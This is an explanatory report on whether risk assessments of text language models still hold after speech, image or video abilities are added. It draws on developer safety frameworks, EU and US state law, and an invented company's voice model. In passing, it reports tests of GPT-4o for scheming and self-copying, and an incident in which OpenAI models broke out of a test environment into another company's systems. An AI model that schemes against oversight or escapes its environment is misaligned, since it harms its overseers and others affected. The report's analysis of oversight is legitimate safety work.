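# Risk assessment when voice, image or video is added to an already assessed language model

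## What it means to add a modality and to assess a model again

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to respond to text with text. The companies that build the most capable models test them for severe risks before release, such as whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Testers do much of this work in writing, by typing a question or setting a task on a computer and grading the response. But people now also talk to these models, show them photographs and ask them for pictures. When a developer adds such an ability to a model it has already tested, someone has to decide whether the earlier results still apply to the new version.

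A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, speech, still images or video. Input and output need separate attention because a model can have one without the other. GPT-4o, the first widely used model with built-in speech, accepts text, audio, images and video but generates only text, audio and images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The trial versions that OpenAI gave to outside testers that year started with audio and text, then added image input in the second round and image output in the third. A new input changes the information the model can receive about the user's situation, and a new output changes what it can present to a listener or viewer.

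### One spoken question in three designs

Suppose a woman, coughing and talking fast, asks her phone whether she can mix two cleaning products. A transcript would show a routine household question, but the cough suggests that she has already mixed them. Developers have three ways to build a system that answers her.

The oldest method is the pipeline, a chain of separate models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain in which one model transcribed the speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The language model can be the same one that answers typed questions, with its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged. It receives the woman's seven words but not her cough. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that such systems ignored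 cues like tone and pacing. A pipeline gives the developer text at two points where a filter can act. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, recommends the chain to those who want to run policy checks on the transcript before the language model responds and generate speech only from an approved answer. A pipeline still differs from its text model, because the transcriber can mishear a product's name and a voice may affect the listener differently from print.

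In a native design, one network takes in the sound and produces the sound. OpenAI trained GPT-4o end to end on text, images and audio, so its weights are not those of an existing text model with audio components added. The cough now reaches the part of the system that composes the answer, and the system can reply in an urgent voice. Filtering is harder because there is no written text between question and reply. For GPT-4o, OpenAI transcribed both sides of the conversation separately and ran its existing text filter on the transcripts. It also built a classifier, a small model that sorts content into permitted and forbidden, to monitor the outgoing audio and cut it off if the voice was not one of the approved presets. Like the pipeline, the transcript filter processes only the words and misses how they are spoken.

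The tool design keeps two models and lets one call the other. GPT-Live, the voice system that OpenAI released in July 2026, has a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time and that passes harder questions to a stronger model, at launch GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this delegation. The voice model has its own new weights, while GPT-5.5's weights are unchanged. If the voice model answers the woman's question by itself, the model that replies has received her cough. If it delegates, GPT-5.5 works from the context that the voice model and the software around it supply, which may not include the cough. Filters can act on the live conversation, which the system can steer, interrupt or end, and again on the delegated work, where GPT-5.5's own safeguards apply. Uberti and Malkani write that parts of the company's safety infrastructure still need separate turns, so a server has to divide the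 overlapping talk into messages first. OpenAI intends to keep replacing the stronger model as it releases newer ones, so the product can become more capable while the voice model stays the same.

The same choice exists for pictures. A language model can write a description for a separate image generator, or it can generate the picture itself, as GPT-4o has done since OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Images are easier to filter than speech because a system can check a finished image and withhold all of it, whereas a listener may hear part of a spoken sentence before there is enough of it for a filter to assess. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* lists checks on the written request, any pictures the user uploads and the finished image before the user sees it.

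### Frameworks, categories, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a certain level. Anthropic and Meta have published frameworks, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) matters most for the cases below. It is the second version of the policy, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that another rewrite was under way in August 2026. The 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

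Tracked categories are the types of severe risk that the framework commits the company to measure. OpenAI has three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). To be listed, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Persuasion was on the list when OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024. The company removed it in 2025, saying it does not meet these criteria, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk categories, with the caveat that the approach to it is still exploratory. Whether OpenAI treats persuasion as a risk to assess therefore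 depends partly on which document one reads, and this difference matters for a model that talks.

Within each risk category, thresholds determine when a model needs safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. For biology, High means that the model gives a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance give the first indication, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or consultation with outside experts,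 before it decides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release. In its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each tracked category and the reasoning behind the decision to release for major deployments. Products with a new modality often get their own card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page, for example, lists separate cards for voice and image systems alongside addenda to the cards of text models. Cards differ widely in content, so a reader who wants to know whether a company "assessed" a voice model has to check what kind of work the company means by that.

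### What "assessment" can mean

A capability evaluation measures what harmful work a model could do, or help a person do, if nothing held it back. Testers therefore try to prevent refusals from limiting the results. OpenAI prescribes the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This effort is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better method. In the biological test of GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version specially trained to respond directly, to help them answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat. The improvement a model brings to people's performance is called its uplift.

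In a carry-over judgement, the developer argues that the new version is close enough to one it has already measured, or plainly weaker, and it may run no new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. When GPT-4o gained image output, OpenAI (2025) said in a footnote that the launch triggered no Preparedness evaluations beyond the original ones. Such judgements can be sound, and repeating every test for every small update would be wasteful, but an outsider can check a judgement only if the developer writes down its reasons.

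A safeguard evaluation measures how reliably refusals, filters and monitors stop disallowed content. Refusals are part of what it measures, whereas in a capability evaluation they can hide what the model is able to do. One result can't replace the other, because a model that refuses 99 in 100 dangerous requests could still be highly capable once somebody finds a way past the refusals, and a model that refuses nothing could be too weak to help anyone. OpenAI's framework separates the two into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage of development.

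One document can cover all of this. The detailed results in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) concern safeguards, meaning how the voice models respond to recorded and synthetic speech about topics such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. On emotional reliance, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the older voice system scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The card covers the tracked categories in one paragraph and three bullet points, which report the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the voice models, without delegation, could not plausibly be High in any category. OpenAI states that it did not run the capability tests for self-improvement because the voice models did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. Readers may or may not find this reasoning persuasive, but they can assess it because the card states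 it.

An invented release shows how a model card can leave a reader with less information. In the spring, a company named Halden tests its text model, Tern, for biological capability and places it just under the company's threshold. In the autumn it releases Tern Voice, a native speech version, with a forty-page card. Sixty outside testers spoke to the model in twenty languages, and the card includes tables on violent speech, imitation of real voices, regional accents and callers in distress. Under the heading "Chemical and biological safety", Halden reports that testers read out 400 requests for help with dangerous substances and that Tern Voice refused 396.

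All of that work is useful, and all of it is safeguard evaluation. The 99 per cent figure appears under a heading that sounds like a capability result, but the card does not include how good the four answers were, or how good the other 396 would have been with the refusals switched off. Halden also never argues that the spring result still holds. A reader who assumes it does is making that judgement for the company, about a model that was already close to the threshold and now has different weights.

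### Where a new modality could touch a risk

A missing capability test matters if the modality could plausibly change the risk in question. Some possible mechanisms come from OpenAI's documents. Testers of GPT-4o were concerned that false claims might persuade more people if the model spoke them emotively, and they found that the model could sometimes interpret contamination in pictures of bacterial growth. In its 2025 note on image output, OpenAI named instructional diagrams as a source of risk distinct from that of earlier models, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* adds that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. Other entries in the grid below are conjectures based on what each modality lets a model take in or produce. AI self-improvement has no column because the only obvious mechanism is a model reading charts of experimental results.

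| Modality | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Harms outside the tracked categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech input | Hands-free questions in the middle of a laboratory step | Spoken orders to an agent that controls a computer | Model hears doubt or mood and adjusts its argument | Identifying a speaker, or guessing traits from a voice |
| Speech output | Live spoken coaching through a procedure | Phone calls that trick staff into giving up passwords | Emotive or emphatic delivery | Imitating a real person's voice; emotional attachment |
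| Image and video input | Diagnosing a failed culture or a wrongly assembled apparatus | Reading screenshots and network diagrams | Model sees a face or a home and adapts to it | Identifying people or places in pictures |
| Image and video output | Instructional diagrams of equipment or steps | Forged identity documents or a fake colleague on a video call | Realistic pictures of events that never happened | Sexual or political deepfakes of real people |

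## When framework texts and laws require a new assessment

Halden, the invented company in the last example, never said whether its spring result on biology still held for the voice version it released in the autumn. The law where it offers the model and the wording of its own framework determine whether it had to. Both usually contain a trigger, a condition that requires a new assessment.

Companies and legislators have used four kinds of trigger for a new assessment. A compute trigger applies once a developer has used a set amount of additional computation for training. A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do notably more than its predecessor. A deployment trigger applies when the developer changes the product or how people access it, for instance by connecting the model to new tools or publishing its weights. A calendar trigger applies after a set number of months,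 whether or not the model has changed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the timing of evaluations among the features they share, but each company combines the triggers differently.

An example with numbers makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Halden trained Tern, its text model, with 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and developers count FLOP to measure how much computation went into a model.) Halden then spends another 5 × 10^23 FLOP teaching Tern to produce speech, which raises the total by 5 per cent to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. As before, Tern's biology result is just under the company's threshold.

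### Rules that count computation

Early frameworks tied new assessments to computation because models trained with more of it tended to do better at almost everything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to repeating its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at a fourfold increase and also required reassessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) used a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

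Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new training method reaches the same performance as the old one with half the operations, each operation under the new method counts twice. Effective compute equals a × C, where C is the number of operations and a is the method's efficiency relative to a fixed baseline. Developers can estimate it by plotting the performance of earlier models against their training compute and finding where the new model's performance falls on that curve.

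Without any gain in efficiency, Tern Voice has 1.05 times the effective compute of Tern, far below the thresholds of two, four and six. To meet the doubling rule, the speech training would have to count as 10^25 FLOP, so each of its operations would have to count as 20 of the original ones. The fourfold rule would require 60, and the sixfold rule 100. Measuring the model's performance instead of its operations probably wouldn't change the outcome, because the curve comes from tests that a text model can take, and a model that has just learned to speak may score the same on them or slightly worse.

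Halden could also build its product with less training than this. In a pipeline, Tern's weights and training compute would stay the same. In the tool design, Halden would train a separate voice model. If that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the new model's training compute would be a twentieth of Tern's, so a rule that compares it with the company's largest model would not apply.

Developers wrote these rules to address a different danger, that a much larger model might acquire abilities nobody had predicted, perhaps halfway through training. The rules required a check at a fixed multiple of compute, before anyone had seen a warning sign. A fixed number also leaves a company less room to argue that nothing important has changed. But compute has become a less reliable guide to ability. OpenAI explained in the April 2025 version of its framework that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities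 without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that version's list of triggers has no compute figure.

### OpenAI's clause on changed deployments

The 2025 framework covers a launch or an update if the system has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an earlier Safeguards Report already deals with the risks in question. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
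- any agentic system, meaning one that acts over many steps by itself, that substantially extends what such systems can do
- a significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model
- incremental updates, or distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output), with unexpectedly significant increases in capability

OpenAI's clause doesn't mention any modality. A new modality fits best under changed deployment conditions, which OpenAI illustrates with "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". Speech is a significant new feature for a text model in the ordinary sense of the words. But the change must also make the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". A company can therefore agree that speech is a significant feature and still conclude that it isn't required to do a new assessment.

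If Halden had copied this clause into its own framework, it could argue that the spring report on capabilities still applies because Tern Voice only turns into speech what Tern could already write. That argument would be fairly strong for a model far below the threshold, but it is weak for Tern. The extra training changed the weights, the earlier result was close to the threshold, and Halden has no Safeguards Report for biology because it never judged that Tern had crossed it. It would be hard to say that Tern Voice has no plausible chance of reaching the threshold.

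The clause can also apply when capability has stayed the same. Suppose Tern had been over the threshold in the spring and Halden had written a Safeguards Report about a filter for typed answers. With a native speech system, that filter would have no typed answers to check. Halden's capabilities report could still be accurate, but its Safeguards Report would describe a system the company no longer used. Because the clause uses "or", the outdated Safeguards Report would be enough to trigger it.

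According to a footnote in the framework, however, when OpenAI has found that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Read literally, the footnote covers safety measures and not testing, but OpenAI attached it to the example of incremental updates, so a reader could take it to cover both. The exception is also circular, because a developer learns of an unexpected increase in capability mainly by testing for one, and the footnote gives it a reason not to expect any.

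When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. A board committee oversees this process. Employees can raise concerns about suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, but people outside the company have no comparable right.

OpenAI has applied this text to new modalities in different ways. For GPT-Live, the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the voice models could not "plausibly be considered High" without delegation follows the wording of the general condition. In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI also promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. For images, the clause allows OpenAI either to run new evaluations or to forgo them. The company said in 2025 that GPT-4o's new picture output triggered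 no further evaluations, whereas its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports biology and cybersecurity tests that it adapted to pictures.

OpenAI has since announced changes that could alter the trigger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, said the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI had already introduced a capability trigger for monitoring, which covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier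 reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices.

By November, OpenAI had also described a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and another when it moves from internal use to outside release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures all place checks earlier in a model's life. They came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, so they focus on what a model might do during training and inside the company. A native speech model would presumably go through the same reviews if OpenAI counted it as a frontier model. The review requirement alone doesn't settle whether a reviewer would then ask for new biology tests.

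### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has moved away from testing each model against a multiple of compute. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, relies on Risk Reports that cover the risks from its models as a group. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, explains that the reports also give Anthropic's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. The policy requires a new report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also publish an account of how that model changes the analysis.

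Under such a policy, Tern Voice would probably not set off the capability trigger, because Halden would compare it with the most capable models in its last report, which include Tern. The calendar trigger would apply eventually. If Halden released the voice version one month after a report, people could use it for up to five months before the next report had to take account of it. Even then, readers would learn whether the biology result still held only if the report discussed speech specifically.

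Anthropic's own staff make the first judgement here too, with some outside checks. GovAI notes that an independent third party reviews a report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic adds to what others already cause. A change of modality does not by itself trigger either check.

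Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also changes often. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic describes version 3.1, of 2 April, as two minor clarifications, one of them to the definition of the threshold for AI research. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anyone checking whether a release called for a new assessment first has to find out which version was in force on the release date.

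Five other large developers have published frameworks. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule, and version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* all date from February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* dates from August 2025. The table paraphrases each edition's provisions for models the company has already assessed.

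| Developer | When a further assessment is due | Tern Voice under the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Due if speech counts as a meaningful new capability |
| Microsoft | At least every six months, to take account of fine-tuning and new tools, as well as before deployment | Due at the next six-month date at the latest |
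| Amazon | Before a major update that could meaningfully enhance the model's underlying capabilities | Depends on whether speech changes an underlying capability or only the interface |
| Meta | Tied to the development and release of frontier models, with no numerical rule for added features | Depends on whether the voice version counts as a new frontier model |
| xAI | Tied mainly to test results at release, with no numerical rule for added features | Depends on whether xAI would treat it as a separate release |

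Google DeepMind's and Amazon's wordings lead to different results for the same product. Under Google DeepMind's, a model that can now speak would naturally count as having a new capability. Amazon's adjective "underlying" makes it easier to argue that the model's knowledge is unchanged and only speech has been added. Both companies let their own staff decide. Microsoft's six-month rule is less open to argument, but the assessment it requires may not be due until after the release.

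### European law

The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed compute threshold instead of a doubling rule. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

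Tern's training used exactly 10^25 FLOP, which is at the threshold but not above it. The speech training raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption now applies. The 5 per cent increase that had no effect under OpenAI's old rule therefore brings Halden a set of legal duties. This has little to do with speech and depends mainly on Tern's starting total. If that had been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same speech training would have left Tern well below the threshold, and if it had been 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Halden would already have had the duties. A fixed total works well for deciding which companies the law covers, but the date on which a model crosses it is almost no evidence of whether the last change mattered.

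The Act's annex on technical documentation requires providers to record the modality and format of a model's inputs and outputs. Another annex lists input and output modalities among the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk, even when its compute is below the threshold. The Commission could therefore cite Tern's new voice as one reason for designating it, but adding a modality does not by itself require a new assessment.

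Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Tern, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The speech training uses 15 per cent of that, so a start-up that licensed Tern and added speech would stay below the threshold. If Halden does the training itself, the guidelines treat the work as part of the same model's life cycle, so Tern Voice is legally still Tern and Halden's duties continue.

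The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, sets out what those duties involve. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to doing a full risk assessment and updating their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes to a model's capabilities through further training, or to how a company builds it into products. A company that makes such a change on purpose must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

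The Code comes closer than most company frameworks to explicitly covering a case like Tern Voice, because the capabilities it lists for consideration as potential sources of systemic risk include processing several modalities, such as text, images, audio and video. Halden would still have to judge whether the change was material, but the list would make it harder to dismiss speech as just a feature of the interface.

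OpenAI (2026), one of the signatories, restates these duties in its own words in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May. It calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. For models under the AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating the report if the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", for example by further training that materially changes capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, or a serious incident.

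OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It regards an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The six-monthly review of a voice version can therefore rely on the judgement about material change that the company made at release.

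The Code provides for tests lighter than a full assessment at trigger points that the company defines, such as dates, amounts of compute or changes in what the model can access. OpenAI words this more loosely, saying that it "may from time to time conduct" such tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Lighter tests would suit a speech version well, because a short automated set could show whether anything had changed, provided that the testers ran it on the new weights and in the new modality.

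When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such a record could help readers more than any of these dates. If Halden kept one, it could write in the spring that its biology result applied only while Tern answered in text. Halden would then have set its own trigger for a new assessment while it had no voice product waiting for release.

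Under European law, Halden initially decides whether a change is material, but the Commission can request its documents, conduct its own evaluation of the model and impose fines. No company framework gives an outsider such powers. The Digital Services Act goes further in one respect by requiring the largest online platforms to assess risks before launching features likely to have a critical impact.

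### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the computation for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Tern Voice used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of that threshold, so the Act does not apply to it, regardless of how much the speech training changed the model.

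Suppose instead that Halden had built Tern with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company would then have to publish a transparency report before or when it released any new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the languages the model supports, its intended uses and its "modalities of output". If Halden's annual revenue is above 500 million dollars, the report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

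This is the clearest mention of output modalities in any of the three laws, but it does not require testing. If the report is due, Halden must tell the public that the model can speak. The law does not classify adding speech as a substantial modification. The list also omits input modalities, so a developer whose model gained the ability to process images from a phone's camera but still answered in text would have nothing new to report under that item.

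California's legislature left the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the companies. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it determines that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet this requirement, but it does not define a substantially modified model, and its conditions for updating a report are the European ones, for models under the AI Act. The closest it comes to a definition is the passage on lighter tests, which refers to an updated model and a changed risk profile. The framework therefore does not establish whether a voice version of GPT-5.5 would need its own report in California.

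New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it would not cover Tern Voice either. For larger models, companies will probably try to satisfy both states with one framework and one set of reports, so the gap in California's law matters more than it would if only one state were involved.

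### Whether developers should judge their own triggers

Nearly every current text ties the requirement for a new assessment to an adjective such as "significant", "material", "meaningful" or "substantial". This is reasonable, because a rule that made every new modality trigger a full assessment would need a definition of "new modality", and some cases would be hard to classify. A second voice preset presumably wouldn't count. It is less clear whether singing would, or whether describing video would count for a model that could already describe photographs, since a video is a series of photographs with sound.

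Full assessments are also expensive, and OpenAI gave the growing frequency of its releases as a reason for relying more on automated evaluations. If the Safety Advisory Group had to commission a laboratory study for each small update, it would have less time for a model that was dangerous. Frequent false alarms could also lead reviewers to expect no problems and approve reports without reading them closely. Developers who rely on judgement can also assess changes that deserve it but that no fixed list would have included, such as a longer thinking time or an unusually good new tool.

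The company that judges whether a change is significant also wants to release the product, which can bias its judgement even when everyone acts in good faith. A new assessment takes time and may result in a requirement for further safeguards, so the company saves money on both if it finds that the change is not significant. A team that has spent a year making a text model speak will tend to describe the result as the same model with a voice, and will usually be right.

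Critics have objected more generally to this kind of looseness in the frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the 2025 text more sensibly structured than the old one, but complains that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Neither piece is mainly about what triggers a new assessment, but the objection applies there too, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act on significant changes if the company also decides which changes are significant.

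It can be hard to notice that OpenAI's promise has changed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warns readers not to rely on the list of changes at the end of OpenAI's document because it is incomplete. To see how the trigger for a new assessment changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions, an outsider has to compare the two texts directly.

A bigger weakness, especially for voice and image models, is that a decision not to assess may leave no public record. If OpenAI decides that the framework does not cover a new feature, or that the launch is not a major one, outsiders learn little from its commitment to publish results. The worst case for the public is a decision that nobody outside the company knows about, as may have happened with Tern Voice.

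Cost is a good reason not to repeat a laboratory study for every feature. It is a much weaker reason not to run a few automated tests on the new weights, although text tests need some adaptation before they can measure what a model does in speech or pictures. It is hardly a reason to omit a written decision. Halden could have explained in a paragraph why it thought the biology result still applied to a model that had been close to the threshold and had since received another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training.

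## Does a test of the text model hold for its voice version?

The paragraph that Halden could have written about Tern Voice would have had to contain an argument. In full, the argument for carrying a text result over to a voice version has four premises:

1. A model's dangerous capability consists of knowledge and reasoning, and the ability to speak adds to neither.
2. A typed test brings out at least as much of that capability as a spoken test would.
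3. The refusals and filters that a developer built for text also work in speech.
4. When a voice model passes a task to another model, that other model's safeguards still apply.

Which of these claims a developer needs depends on how the text model performed. If Tern were far below the biology threshold, Halden could rely on the two claims about capability, because a model too weak to help anyone needs no special safeguards. If Tern were above the threshold, Halden would already have accepted that the model is dangerous and would have to show that its refusals and filters still work when people talk to it. Delegation combines these cases, because a weak voice model can get its answers from a strong text model.

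### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, at first with text output only. Tests of its speech began before the release and continued for weeks afterwards. From early March to late June, OpenAI gave successive versions to more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. In this work, which developers call red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave before the public can.

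In the first of four phases, 10 people held single exchanges with an early version of the model. In the second, 30 people held longer conversations with a version that had some safeguards, and in the third, 65 people tested versions closer to the final one. The last phase, also with 65 people, took place in the ChatGPT app for iPhones, where testers talked to the model in real time and could show it video. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, about twelve weeks after the public began using the model through text.

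The testers focused mostly on speech, and their findings led to several of the measured tests in the card. But OpenAI measured most of the dangerous capabilities in text, sometimes with images.

| Test of GPT-4o | What it involved | In text | In speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions | Yes | No |
| Biological threats | Helping experts and novices answer questions about creating a threat | Yes | No |
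| Model autonomy | Copying itself, obtaining resources, software and research engineering | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | Shifting people's political opinions | Yes | Yes |
| METR's assessment | 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and research | Yes | No |
| Apollo Research's assessment | 14 tasks on reasoning about itself and about others | Yes | No |
| Medical knowledge | 22 exam-style tests | Yes | No |
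| Refusals | Responses to disallowed and to harmless requests | Yes | Yes |

METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed GPT-4o after its text release. METR found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, in which a model gets around human oversight to reach a goal.

The text results may have been weaker than they look. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests for the May release into one week to meet the launch date, and that some employees thought the new process had failed. The company denied cutting corners. An argument that the text results also hold for the voice version can be no stronger than the original assessment, because it repeats anything missed in a hurried text test.

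### Knowledge, reasoning and what speech could add

Speech seems unlikely to help a model with the most technical kinds of harmful work. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It completed 19 per cent of the high-school tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 1 per cent of the professional ones. It often kept to a strategy that had already failed or missed the insight a task required, and hearing the instructions aloud would not have fixed either problem. It also scored zero in 100 trials on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and operate independently. A developer whose model fails by this much can add speech with little concern about these risks.

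Persuasion is different, because a speaker's delivery can be part of the capability. It was also the only tracked category that OpenAI measured in both modalities, with GPT-4o rated marginally Medium in text and Low in speech. Here the text result overstated the voice version's risk, which is a safer error than understating it.

Assessors can no longer rely on GPT-4o's wide margins in the other categories when they judge newer voice models. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for outside developers. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls it the company's first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports the company's claim that it reasons as well as GPT-5. Since August 2025 OpenAI has treated the reasoning version of GPT-5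 as High in biology and chemistry. If capability consists of knowledge and reasoning, and the voice model reasons as well as GPT-5, then it may be High in those areas too.

That conclusion may be wrong. "GPT-5-class" is a phrase from a product announcement, and the gains OpenAI published are on tests of spoken reasoning and instruction-following, which measure little knowledge of biology. The voice model may also have less knowledge than GPT-5. But a developer who applies a text model's results to its voice version when they are reassuring also has to apply them when they aren't, or explain why the two cases differ.

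OpenAI's announcement gives no such explanation. Its safety section describes classifiers that can halt a conversation, extra guardrails that developers can add, and usage policies against spam and deception. It doesn't mention a system card or a result under the Preparedness Framework. A newsletter, *Model Drop*, says OpenAI published a system card with the launch and that the model's classification "stays at Medium".

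That rating is doubtful. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework in April 2025, so a model released in May 2026 could not have received a Medium under the version then in force. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall under the old framework, and the newsletter may have applied that rating to the newer model. A card could still exist even though OpenAI's index of safety documents doesn't include one, because the index lists only recent updates. Without a card, there is no published basis for saying that OpenAI rated GPT-Realtime-2 at any level.

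### Typing as a test of a model that talks

Typing helps testers find the most a model can do, because they can paste in code or a table of results, let the model work through many steps and read each one. Much of that material makes no sense when read aloud, so OpenAI left tasks heavy in mathematical or scientific notation out of its spoken tests of GPT-4o.

A voice model also has to reply quickly enough to avoid an awkward pause. GPT-Realtime-2 has five levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI set the default to low to keep replies fast. At higher levels, the model can fill the wait with phrases such as "let me check that". A spoken test at the default setting would probably understate what the model can do, so a developer who tested in speech would need to put as much effort into elicitation as in text.

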